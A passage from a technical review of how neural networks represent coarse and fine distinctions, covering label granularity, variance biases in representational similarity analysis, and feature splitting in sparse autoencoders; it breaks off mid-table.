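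Findings about natural groups conflict less. Kleinman and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100's 20 groups, and its final representation held little more information than it needed to predict the group labels. Information about the 100 classes didn't visibly rise and then fall during training, so the network may never have learned much about them.

### Why rare features stay weak

*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, a network trained on coarse labels barely learns the features of the fine classes. The proof uses artificial data with two coarse classes, such as dogs and cats, each containing k fine classes.

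An image in this model is a collection of patches. A typical picture of a beagle has some patches with a feature common to all dogs, about as many with a feature specific to beagles, and others with only noise. A patch with feature v has the form x = αv + ζ, where α is close to 1 and ζ is random noise. The features are equally strong and at right angles to one another. The model also includes hard images, which lack the common feature and contain distracting patterns. A close-up of fur is a real-life example.

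The network has one layer of trained ReLU neurons, whose responses it adds up over the patches. The proof follows these neurons through training:

1. At the start, each feature has a similar number of neurons that happen to respond to it.
2. Each training update strengthens these neurons roughly in proportion to how often their feature appears among images with the same label. With k equally common breeds, the beagle feature appears in only 1/k of the dog images, so its neurons grow about k times more slowly than those for the common dog feature.
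3. Once the common feature is enough to label the images correctly, the loss is small and growth almost stops. The response to the common feature is then of order log d, where d is the number of values in a patch. The response to a breed's feature is at most of order (log d)/k.

With 100 breeds, the response to each breed's feature would therefore be about a hundredth of the response to the common feature. The network labels typical images correctly but gets a substantial fraction of the hard ones wrong, even after any training time polynomial in d. If the images are labelled by breed, the common feature and the breed's own feature appear equally often under each label, so the network learns both and can recognise a dog even when the common feature is missing.

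This is compatible with the network recovering ten classes from five labels. The theorem assumes that the merged classes share a feature, but airplanes and dogs have no obvious shared feature, so the network needs separate features for each. The theorem also assumes many narrow classes, with k growing as d grows, while each of the five labels covered only two classes.

Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem limits only how prominent the breeds are in the activations, so a probe might still recover them.

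The theorem also describes an extreme case, because the training data contain no hard images. Hong and colleagues say they chose this to show the bias in an exaggerated form. Real photographs include some dogs without the usual dog features, which should push a network somewhat toward learning the rarer ones. Hong and colleagues expect this effect to be limited, because a network may overfit its training data before it learns the rarer features.

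### When fine labels help with a coarse task

If coarse labels leave useful features unlearned, training on finer labels should help even when the final task is coarse. In *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity*, an earlier version of the same work, Hong, Cui and colleagues (2023) trained a vision transformer at each of several levels of label detail on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. They then continued training each model on ImageNet's usual thousand classes.

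| Number of labels in the first stage | Final accuracy on the thousand classes |
|---|---|
| 21,843 | 82.5% |
| 5,995 | 81.3% |
| 2,281 | 80.3% |
| 519 | 77.5% |
| 160 | 75.5% |
| 38 | 72.8% |

A network trained only on ImageNet reached 77.9%, so the first stage did not help when it had 519 labels or fewer, even though it used many more images. However, the final task was itself fine-grained. The table therefore shows that coarse labels prepare a network badly for finer distinctions, which is not quite what the theorem is about.

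A second experiment was closer to the theorem. It used the same images from the iNaturalist 2021 dataset in both stages, and the final task was to sort the organisms into 11 broad groups. Finer biological labels in the first stage reduced the final error up to around a thousand labels, beyond which the error rose again. Giving every image its own label worked very badly, and so did splitting the groups at random. Finer labels seem to help only if they correspond to consistent differences between the images.

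In *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2026) found that even meaningful fine labels can hurt performance. They grouped eight classes into two coarse classes of four, then compared a network trained on the two coarse labels with one trained on all eight fine labels. To get a coarse answer from the second network, they added up its probabilities for the four classes in each group. On four image datasets, the fine labels helped small networks when there were few training images relative to the number of adjustable weights. With more images, the coarse labels worked better.

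The two kinds of training are closely related, because the fine loss is the coarse loss plus an extra term:

L_fine = L_coarse + L_intra-class.

The extra term penalises confusion within a coarse class. Suppose a network is given an image of a beagle and assigns a probability of 0.5 to beagle, 0.4 to other dogs and 0.1 to everything else. The fine loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.693. The coarse loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.105, since the network assigns 0.9 to dogs as a whole. The remaining 0.588 is −ln(0.5/0.9), the penalty for assigning probability to other dogs. When data are scarce, many solutions fit the coarse labels, and the extra term may lead the network to a better one. When data are plentiful, the extra term can make the network use capacity on distinctions that the coarse task doesn't need.

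How much of that effort is wasted depends on what Pirovano and colleagues call *boundary redundancy*. Redundancy is high when the task is to separate animals from vehicles, because the network doesn't need the boundary between cats and dogs. It is low when the task is to separate cats and trucks from dogs and cars, because that boundary is then essential. In small networks, fine labels never helped with the first task and consistently helped with the second.

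This is much the same as the contrast between natural and random groups. With random groups, the coarse task already requires the network to separate many of the fine classes, which is probably why they remain distinguishable in the activations. Pirovano and colleagues measured only accuracy on the coarse task, so their results support this explanation only indirectly.

They also had no general way to calculate boundary redundancy for photographs, and judged it mostly by intuition. To control it exactly, they made an artificial dataset of points on concentric circles. The coarse label alternated from one circle to the next, and they varied how much they mixed the fine classes within each circle. The network trained on fine labels did worse at the coarse task as the mixing increased.

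The pattern may not always hold in large networks. In AlexNet, a much larger image classifier, Pirovano and colleagues saw the trend reverse when the weights greatly outnumbered the images, and they could not fully explain why. Kleinman and colleagues also found a benefit from fine labels with natural groups. Training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100's 100 classes for the first 20 epochs, before switching to the 20 group labels, raised its final accuracy on the groups from 83.5% to 85.6%. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so this could be another case of fine labels helping because data are scarce.

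### Differences within a species

Even species labels are coarse for some purposes, because they leave out whether an animal is male or female, young or adult. Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *BIOCLIP 2*, studied what happens to these differences in a model trained to recognise species. BioCLIP 2 learned to match 214 million images of organisms with their names, including common names and scientific classifications from kingdom down to species. The images covered about 952,000 taxa (species or other biological groups).

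The model became better at distinguishing males from females, and juveniles from adults, as the training set grew from 1 million to 10 million, 50 million and finally 214 million images. It therefore had not collapsed each species to a point, which would have erased these differences. It also became better at recognising a species in one form when a classifier was given examples of only the other, such as identifying adults from examples of juveniles.

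This is possible if the two kinds of difference lie in different directions. Gu and colleagues measured the overlap with an explained-variance ratio,

ρ = ‖UᵀD‖² / ‖D‖².

Each column of D is the difference between two forms of a species, such as juvenile and adult. U contains perpendicular directions that span the differences between species, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. If a juvenile differs from an adult by 3 units along the species directions and 4 units perpendicular to them, ρ is 9/25, or 0.36. A value of 0 means the differences within species are perpendicular to the differences between species. In BioCLIP 2, ρ fell as the training set grew.

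A low ρ would be expected by chance, because BioCLIP 2's vectors have 768 dimensions and a random direction would barely overlap with the few directions that separate a handful of species. The decrease in ρ with more data is better evidence that training changed how the model arranges these differences.

Gu and colleagues also measured how well the forms separate, using the Fisher discriminant ratio:

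FDR = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / (σ_A² + σ_B²).

Here μ_A and μ_B are the average vectors for two forms, such as males and females, and σ_A and σ_B measure the spread around each average. As scale increased, the distance between the averages shrank, but the spread shrank more, so the ratio rose. Differences between the sexes therefore became smaller in absolute terms but easier to recover.

Their explanation starts from the training loss, which compares an image's vector with the vector for each species name by taking dot products. Let μ_s be the vector for the correct name and δ the image's deviation from it. When the species are well separated and δ is small, the part of the loss that depends on δ is approximately

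δᵀ[(1/2τ²)(Σ_k w_k μ_k μ_kᵀ − μ_s μ_sᵀ)]δ.

The constant τ sets how sharply the model distinguishes between names, and w_k is the probability it gives to species k. Every term contains a dot product between δ and a species vector. If δ is at right angles to all of these vectors, the expression is zero, so reducing this loss does not require removing the deviation.

The argument shows that differences within a species can survive, but not that they must. It would also apply to ordinary classifiers, since their outputs depend on dot products too, and many of these classifiers show neural collapse. Gu and colleagues give two reasons why BioCLIP 2 is different. First, its class vectors come from names, and related species share parts of their names, which keeps their vectors from spreading out evenly. Second, it has far more classes than 768 dimensions could hold at equal distances.

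The large number of classes is also a problem for the explanation, because hundreds of thousands of species vectors could easily span all 768 dimensions, leaving no direction at right angles to all of them. The argument can still hold approximately, because species that the model would never confuse with the correct one have weights w_k close to zero. A difference between males and females then only has to be at right angles to the directions that separate a species from its close competitors.

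Gu and colleagues have not proved that more data should make the forms easier to separate, and species labels may not be the only cause. BioCLIP 2 started from a CLIP model already trained on ordinary captioned images, and its own training included more of these images to preserve general knowledge. The larger runs used more of them, up to 26 million, and some of the captions may have mentioned an animal's sex or age.

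## Experiments with simple and complex features planted in the data

With photographs, it is hard to tell why a network represents one distinction more strongly than another, because several possible reasons occur together. The difference between animals and vehicles, for example, is easy to see, common in the data and useful for the task. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, separated such factors by training small networks on artificial data with features of known difficulty. Even when a network computed a simple feature and a complex one equally well, the simple feature usually accounted for far more of the variance in its activations.

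### The basic experiment

Each input is a list of zeros and ones. The simple feature is the value of a single entry, which the main experiments repeat in four places. The complex feature is whether four other entries contain an odd number of ones (their parity). Knowing three of the four does not help predict the parity, so the network has to combine all four. The remaining entries are noise. Each feature is present in half of the inputs, and the two are statistically independent.

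The network is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain stack of layers. Its last hidden layer has 64 units and feeds two outputs, one per feature. Each output comes from a weighted sum of the same 64 activations, so both features have the same role at this layer. After training on 4,096 examples, the network computed both features correctly on new inputs.

To measure how strongly the layer represents a feature, the researchers used a linear regression to predict the activations from the feature's value, which is the reverse of what a probe does. The share of variance that the feature explains is

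R² = 1 − E‖φ − Wf‖² / E‖φ‖²,

where φ is the activation vector minus its overall average, f is the feature's value, Wf is the best linear prediction, and E is an average over inputs. In the earlier example of dogs and cats, with noise of 1, species would explain 97% of the variance and breed 1%.

Lampinen and colleagues report in *Representation biases* that the simple feature explained over 50% of the variance in the MLP, while parity explained only around 5%. A plot of the first two principal components showed clusters for the simple feature but not for parity, which appeared on the third component. Each extra simple feature in the task moved parity one component further down. Parity was easier to see in t-SNE plots until the task had four simple features.

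The network learned the simple feature almost immediately, but the simple feature's variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was improving fastest at parity, the complex feature. Learning the complex feature therefore increased the simple one's lead in variance.

### Order, frequency and position

Networks usually learn simple features first, just as deep linear networks learn broad distinctions first. Lampinen and colleagues separated the effect of difficulty from that of learning order by training some networks on the harder feature, parity, before adding the simple one. This narrowed the gap in how much variance the two features explained, but the simple feature still explained more.

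A feature present in only 10% of the inputs explained less variance than an equally difficult feature present in 50%. The researchers suggest that common features receive more training updates and are therefore learned earlier, but part of the difference comes from how variance is calculated. If a feature is present in a fraction p of inputs and shifts the activations by a distance d, it contributes a variance of d²p(1 − p). This is 0.25d² for the common feature and 0.09d² for the rare one, so the rare feature would explain only 36% as much variance even if it shifted the activations just as far. A dog breed that makes up 1% of the photographs would explain only 4% as much as a feature present in half of them. Fine categories are usually rarer than coarse ones, so they tend to score lower on this measure even when they shift the activations equally far.

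The effect of position appeared in transformers that read 40 letters and gave eight answers in sequence, such as whether a group of letters matched a particular string. Across 128 datasets with shuffled answer orders, features whose answers came earlier generally explained more variance in the last layer of the decoder, which produces the answers. Position had little effect in the encoder, which reads the input.

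| Input | Network | Feature that explained more variance |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros and ones | MLP | A single entry, over parity |
| Nested brackets | Transformer encoder | Depth of nesting |
| Nested brackets | Transformer decoder | Type of the first bracket |
| Sentences from a small grammar | Transformer encoder | Sentence structure |
| Sentences from a small grammar | Transformer decoder | Which nouns fill the main roles |
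| Images of one object | Plain convolutional network | Colour, over texture and shape |
| Images of one object | ResNet-18 | Shape, over texture and colour |

A fine distinction can explain more variance than a coarse one. Near the output, the identity of a noun explained much more variance than whether it was singular or plural, a coarser distinction with only two values. Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible answers, because each answer has its own output unit.

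ResNet-18 is another exception, since it learned colour first but ended up representing shape more strongly. When the image contained two other objects, it favoured colour and texture instead. MLPs trained with moderate dropout (randomly silencing units during training) and the Adam optimiser slightly favoured the complex feature by the end of training. Networks generally favour simple features, but not reliably enough to predict which feature will dominate in a new network.

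### Why complex features take up less variance

Learning order explains part of the gap. The rest seems to arise because the intermediate steps in a nonlinear computation spread its variance over several patterns of activation.

The smallest parity problem has two inputs, X and Y, and asks whether exactly one of them is 1. Two hidden units can solve it in at least two ways:

| X, Y | Answer | Code 1: "only X", "only Y" | Code 2: "at least one", "both" |
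|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The next layer gets the answer by adding the two units in code 1, or by subtracting "both" from "at least one" in code 2. In both codes, the answer explains only a third of the variance, even though the units do nothing except compute it. The other two thirds separate (1, 0) from (0, 1) in code 1, and (0, 0) from (1, 1) in code 2. Each code discards a difference that the other keeps, so no transformation can convert one into the other. RSA, using ordinary distances between the four inputs, gives a correlation of −0.79 between the codes, so two networks that compute the same function would look nearly opposite.

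To allow for this spreading in the MLP, Lampinen and colleagues predicted the activations from all 16 possible patterns of the four parity entries, instead of from parity alone, which captures any intermediate step that uses only those entries. The gap remained large when the network had learned both features together. It disappeared when the network had learned parity first, and in some cases reversed slightly in favor of the complex feature. Both causes are therefore needed to explain the gap.

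### How RSA can overlook a complex feature

*Representation biases* argues from these results that PCA, RSA and regressions that predict activations can mislead, because they all give more weight to signals with more variance. If simple features have more variance for reasons unrelated to their role in the output, these analyses will over-represent simple features and miss complex ones.

Suppose that several networks look at cards with a red or blue background and some dots on each side. Network A reports the background colour and whether the number of dots on the left is odd. Network B reports the background colour and whether the number on the right is odd. Network C reports only the background, and network D only the parity on the left. Each network represents colour, if it reports it, as +3 or −3 on one axis and parity as +1 or −1 on another. The variances are then 9 and 1, close to the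 ratio in the MLP. There are eight kinds of card, and comparing the distances between them gives these correlations:

| Comparison | Shared feature | RSA correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Background | 0.90 |
| A and C | Background | 0.97 |
| A and D | Parity on the left | 0.03 |

A and B look almost the same because they share one simple feature, yet a probe for parity on the left would be perfectly accurate on A and no better than chance on B. A and D look unrelated, even though D performs half of A's task.

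*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) had already reported this pattern in trained networks. An MLP that computed both a simple and a complex feature closely resembled one trained only on the simple feature. In the 2024 experiments, two networks that computed the same pair of parities could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only simple features. Using cosine instead of Euclidean distance gave similar results.

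Networks that do the same task about equally well can also appear different when their representations are compared. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, trained 1,000 small networks to reproduce rotated copies of a handwritten character. Each hidden unit came to respond to a range of angles, but the ranges began at different angles in different networks. The further apart two networks' ranges began, the lower their score on centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure closely related to RSA. The starting angle made no clear difference to how well a network reproduced the images.

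### Whether the differences are real

One could object that "bias" is the wrong word, because parity requires a different computation from copying an entry and a faithful measurement should show a difference. The difference in variance also affects new classifiers trained on the MLP's activations. Lampinen and colleagues trained such classifiers using labels that both features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the simple one.

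In *Representation biases*, Lampinen and colleagues are sympathetic to this reply but say that their main point still holds. An analysis can describe the variance accurately and still mislead researchers about what a network computes. This seems right. The reply shows that prominence is a real property of a representation, but not that it is a good measure of how much the network uses a feature.

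A stronger version of the reply would be that useful networks have to arrange their activations in a particular way. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) found limited support for this. They proved that two-layer linear networks can produce the same outputs from almost any arrangement of hidden activations. In a nonlinear network trained on handwritten digits, they rearranged the activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted labels.

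Requiring the linear networks to tolerate noise in their weights removed this freedom, though requiring tolerance to input noise did not. The damage from weight noise grows with ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖², where H contains the hidden activations and W₂ the output weights. Minimising this sum fixes all the similarities between the inputs' hidden activations, so the geometry reflects the task. However, two independent outputs of equal size would get equal shares of the variance in this solution, so robustness doesn't explain, at least in the linear case, why a simple feature should get ten times as much as a complex one.

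### Which measurements avoid the bias

Linear probes largely avoid this problem. The MLP's output layer is itself a linear classifier that predicts both features correctly, so a linear probe on the same activations can too, no matter how little of the variance parity explains. A failed probe can also be informative. In one of Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, probes recovered the complex feature reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better.

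A probe can only test for a feature the researcher already has in mind, and nobody would think of testing the parity of four particular entries without knowing the task. Many probes also penalise large weights, which shrinks the predictions from low-variance features the most. Ridge regression, a common example, multiplies the unpenalised prediction along an axis of variance s² by s²/(s² + λ), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 10, a feature with variance 100 keeps 91% of its predicted size, while one with variance 1 keeps 9%.

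Similarity measures also differ in how much weight they give high-variance features. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, showed that several of these measures amount to comparing the best linear readouts from two networks, averaged over many possible tasks. Linear CKA penalises only the size of the readout weights, so it favours high-variance features. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) instead penalises the size of the readout's output, which has the same effect as whitening the activations. For networks A and B in the card example, linear CKA gives a similarity of 0.99 and CCA gives 0.50, which is fairer because the networks share one feature out of two.

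Ignoring variance creates a different problem in real networks, because noise then counts as much as anything else. The MLP's 64-unit layer feeds only two outputs, so at most two directions in it can affect the answers, but CCA would give the other 62 equal weight.

Interventions can test directly whether the network uses a feature. Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the MLP's average activations with a feature present and with it absent, then added multiples of this difference to the activations or subtracted them. They could flip every answer about parity without changing any answer about the simple feature, and vice versa. Parity needed a smaller change because its two groups of activations were closer together.

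A low-variance direction can also matter a great deal in recurrent networks, which carry activations forward from one time step to the next. In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026), the sixth principal component explained 4.1% of the variance, but holding it fixed reduced performance without cues by 93%.

Interventions don't solve the problem of finding features. Researchers often use PCA, clustering or regression to choose what to intervene on, so they may never test a complex feature. A strong intervention on one feature can also override another feature's contribution and make it seem irrelevant. Lampinen and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study the signals that are easiest to detect. They recommend describing a network's behaviour as completely as possible, because behaviour that the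 known features can't explain shows that the analysis has missed something.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to find features without anyone specifying them in advance, but their training usually favours high-variance signals too. A sparse autoencoder that failed to capture parity at all could still explain about 95% of the variance in the MLP's last hidden layer.

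## Sparse autoencoders: how concepts split as the dictionary grows

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a list of candidate features, and the categories in that list depend on its length. One SAE has one feature for San Francisco, while a larger one trained on the same model has eleven. Researchers disagree about whether the longer list is closer to the network's own categories.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

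SAEs are a response to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that some decoder must be able to recover each feature. For example, a network can store two features on one axis, one as positive values and the other as negative. A ReLU separates them correctly unless both are active at once, so it makes fewer mistakes when the features are rarer. The best linear decoder explains only half the variance of each feature.

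An SAE tries to undo this overlap. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer language model. An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a strength for each latent:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The decoder gives each latent a direction dᵢ and rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

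x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts both parts to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, pushes most strengths to zero, and λ controls how large the penalty is. The penalty multiplies each strength by the length of its direction, so the SAE can't lower it just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. Some newer designs, called TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths for each input.

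The dictionary size is the number of latents. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer with 512 neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. The loss has no term for meaning or for how the model later uses the activations.

### One latent becomes several

In the dictionary with 512 latents, one latent responds to base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of characters. Three respond to it in the dictionary with 4,096 latents, and many more do in the one with 16,384. Bricken and colleagues call this *feature splitting*.

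One of the three latents responds mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The digit latent gives a much lower score to another digit as the next token, which makes sense because the model's tokeniser would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token. The third had no obvious rule, but the researchers eventually found that it responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text, a distinction they hadn't thought to look for.

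Other latents split by subject. A latent for the word "the" in mathematical writing makes next words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. Larger dictionaries have one latent for "the" in machine learning, which makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and another for "the" in abstract algebra, which does the same for "quotient" and "subgroup". Latents at one dictionary size can merge as well as split at the next, so they don't form a neat tree.

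Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would recover an ideal set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters. A small dictionary covers each cluster with one broad latent. On this view, the finest features are the real ones, and a smaller dictionary usefully summarizes them.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. One San Francisco latent in the smallest SAE split into two in the next and eleven in the largest. The two larger SAEs also had a group of earthquake latents with no apparent counterpart in the smallest, so not every new latent came from a split.

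### How common a concept has to be

Templeton and colleagues also looked for latents dedicated to particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100–200 concepts in each category. Whether a concept had its own latent depended closely on how often its name occurred in the training text. The chance of having one passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents (those active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens).

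| Latents | Share that were dead | Live latents | Frequency at which a concept had an even chance of its own latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | a little under once per 1.0 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | a little under once per 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million | a little under once per 11.7 million tokens |

If the pattern continues, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. The loss should lead to roughly this result, because a latent for such a rare concept could reduce the error on only one token in a billion.

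The frequencies are approximate because they come from searching for each name as a separate word, so the count for "lead" includes the verb. The SAEs' training text closely resembled Claude's, so the correlation alone can't show whether rare concepts were missing from the model or only from the dictionary.

Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs in their largest SAE, although Claude could list every borough. This suggests that at least some latents were missing because of the dictionary rather than the network. A missing latent is therefore weak evidence that a network blurs a distinction. The SAE can also represent a concept by combining broader latents. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City.

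### What the Golden Gate Bridge latent responds to

A latent with a narrow name can respond to a broad range of inputs. One latent in the largest dictionary has almost all of its highest activations on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, but it also responds more weakly to other San Francisco landmarks and to similar bridges and monuments elsewhere.

Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 texts that activated the Golden Gate Bridge latent matched its name. The texts that activated it strongly all matched well, but the match got worse as the activation weakened. Critics replied that, by these ratings, the median text that activates the latent is irrelevant to the bridge, so the name describes only the top of its range. The best-known demonstration also used an extreme value. Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge when the researchers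 fixed the latent at ten times its highest normal activation.

Templeton and colleagues suggest that the weak activations could reflect low confidence that the bridge is present, a looser relation to the bridge, flaws in the SAE, or interference between overlapping directions. They argue that very weak activations matter little because the largest ones affect the model most, and that rounding small values to zero can make latents more specific without adding much error.

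That is a reason to ignore the faintest activations. But if Claude also uses the moderate ones, the latent functions as something broader than its name suggests, perhaps a feature for landmarks that activates most strongly for one of them.

### Finer features or compounds

The eleven San Francisco latents may correspond to eleven concepts that Claude represents separately. Alternatively, each latent may combine a general San Francisco feature with another feature, such as tourism, because combining them lowers the SAE's loss.

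Suppose the network with three colours and three shapes represents a red circle by adding a "red" direction and a "circle" direction, both of length 1 and at right angles. An SAE with six latents, one per colour and one per shape, uses two of them at strength 1, so its penalty is 2λ. An SAE with nine latents, one per combination, uses only "red circle", at a strength equal to the length of the sum, √2, so its penalty is about 1.41λ. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the SAE with nine latents has the lower loss even though the network has only six features. Training a TopK SAE similarly favours compounds, because a compound takes up one of the k places instead of two. *C²R* (2026) proves for a pair of latents that both kinds of SAE favour splitting when the reconstruction is equally good.

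Splitting can lower the loss even when the data have no finer structure. Shi and colleagues describe an example by Makelov and colleagues in which the data came from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best two-latent dictionary at every penalty weight up to about 7.

Nested categories are especially prone to this problem. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives a condition that features must meet to stay separate at an optimum of the loss. One way to meet it, whatever the features' directions, is for each feature to be off sometimes while the others vary over their full range. Independent features can meet it this way, but "dog" and "animal" can't, because "dog" is never active when "animal" is off.

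Splitting may also indicate that a single feature has several dimensions, like the circle of weekdays in language models. An SAE allowed only one active latent per input needs many directions to cover a circle. Ten evenly spaced directions miss up to 9.5% of a point's squared length, and a hundred miss up to 0.1%. With two active latents, four directions (up, down, left and right) reconstruct every point exactly. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that splitting is unavoidable when the error must be low and the SAE can activate fewer latents than the feature has dimensions. In that case, the whole circle should be treated as one feature, and its latents are neither finer features nor compounds.

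Most of these arguments describe the minimum of the loss, which training may not reach. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial data with nested features. None recovered all the true features, and none merged them as the theory predicts for the optimum. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but their latents' directions typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.5–0.7 with the true ones, and about ten times too many latents were active. So even if compounds lower the loss, a particular latent in a trained SAE may not be one.

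### Moving latents between dictionaries and taking them apart

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) studied eight trained SAEs for GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents each, and two for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

Leask and colleagues' first method, *SAE stitching*, adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it *novel*. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. They call this a *reconstruction latent* and use it to replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE. Testing every combination would take too long, so they classified latents by the cosine similarity of their directions. For GPT-2, they counted a latent as novel if its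 similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close match in a smaller SAE with 768 latents. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. This latent captured information that the smaller SAE had missed, rather than a finer version of something it already represented.

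Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square". To look for such compounds, Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE*, an SAE whose inputs are the decoder directions of another SAE. It described each of 49,152 latents with about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with E.

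Given descriptions of the meta-latents that make up a latent, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which suggests that large dictionaries partly recombine the latents of small ones.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task. The evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete is strong, but the evidence that large ones contain compounds is weaker, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. The rest could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Related features could also have similar directions because they have similar effects on the model's output, an explanation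 Bricken and colleagues had already given. A direction that partly breaks down into "scientist" and "German" could therefore still belong to a feature that the model uses as a unit.

### When two latents count as one feature

Stitching treats latents as equivalent when their directions are similar. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare this criterion with two others: whether the latents are active on the same inputs, and whether removing them changes the model's output in the same way. They prove that two latents can have the same direction but never be active together, or always be active together but have directions at right angles.

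Feature splitting easily produces such disagreement. Suppose a broad latent splits into parts that share its direction but divide its inputs among them. Each part then has a direction similarity of 1 with the original, but an activation similarity of only √p, where p is the part's share of the original's total squared activation. This is 0.71 for each of two equal parts and 0.30 for each of eleven. Comparing directions would therefore match all eleven parts to the original, while comparing activations would match none of them well.

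Suvorikova and colleagues match latents across dictionaries by degree rather than yes or no. They weight each latent by its share of its dictionary's total squared activation. An algorithm then assigns the weight of one dictionary's latents to the latents of another, favouring pairs with similar activations. In two SAEs trained on a tiny story-writing model, one latent in each responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". The algorithm assigned 98.75% of the first latent's weight to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's weight, so the first looks like a part of the second.

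This approach measures how closely two dictionaries agree on a chosen set of inputs, and the result can change with the inputs. It doesn't identify a correct granularity, and a good match doesn't prove that the latents mean the same thing or have the same effect on the output.

### A test for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea that a model has a correct list of features. They assume that the model builds each activation vector from a large set of features, with at most K active at once. They also assume that every combination of K features occurs, with strengths that vary freely, and that the features' directions are distinct enough. Under these assumptions, they prove that the list is unique in the sense that no other exact description can use fewer active features per input, and any with a shorter list needs at least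 2K active features for some inputs. They call the features on this list *atomic*.

The coloured shapes break the theorem's assumptions, so they don't contradict it. No shape is red and blue at once, and redness and roundness are always at full strength when present. If the strengths varied freely, a single "red circle" direction could reproduce only one ratio of red to round, and nine compounds would not be enough. So whether compounds can replace their parts depends on how the features vary in real activations.

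Nested categories also violate the assumptions, so Peng and colleagues treat them separately. If "dog" is active only when "animal" is, part of the "animal" direction can move from one feature to the other without changing their sum. The features' directions are therefore not unique, although the set of inputs that activates each feature is. In this theory, the correct granularity includes several levels at once, such as food, potatoes and hash browns.

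The theory predicts that larger SAEs recover more of the atomic features, starting with the most common, if the number of active latents is suitable. Common features should therefore persist as the dictionary grows. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger SAEs. Matching by activation instead gave 60% for one model and 66% for the other.

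These results are compatible with stitching, because a larger dictionary can keep most of a smaller one's features and still add many new ones.

The theory also predicts that a broad latent lost through splitting should return in a large enough dictionary. Peng and colleagues followed features for the first letters of an input. This table gives the share of inputs with each beginning that activated the broad latent for "a":

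| Latents in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
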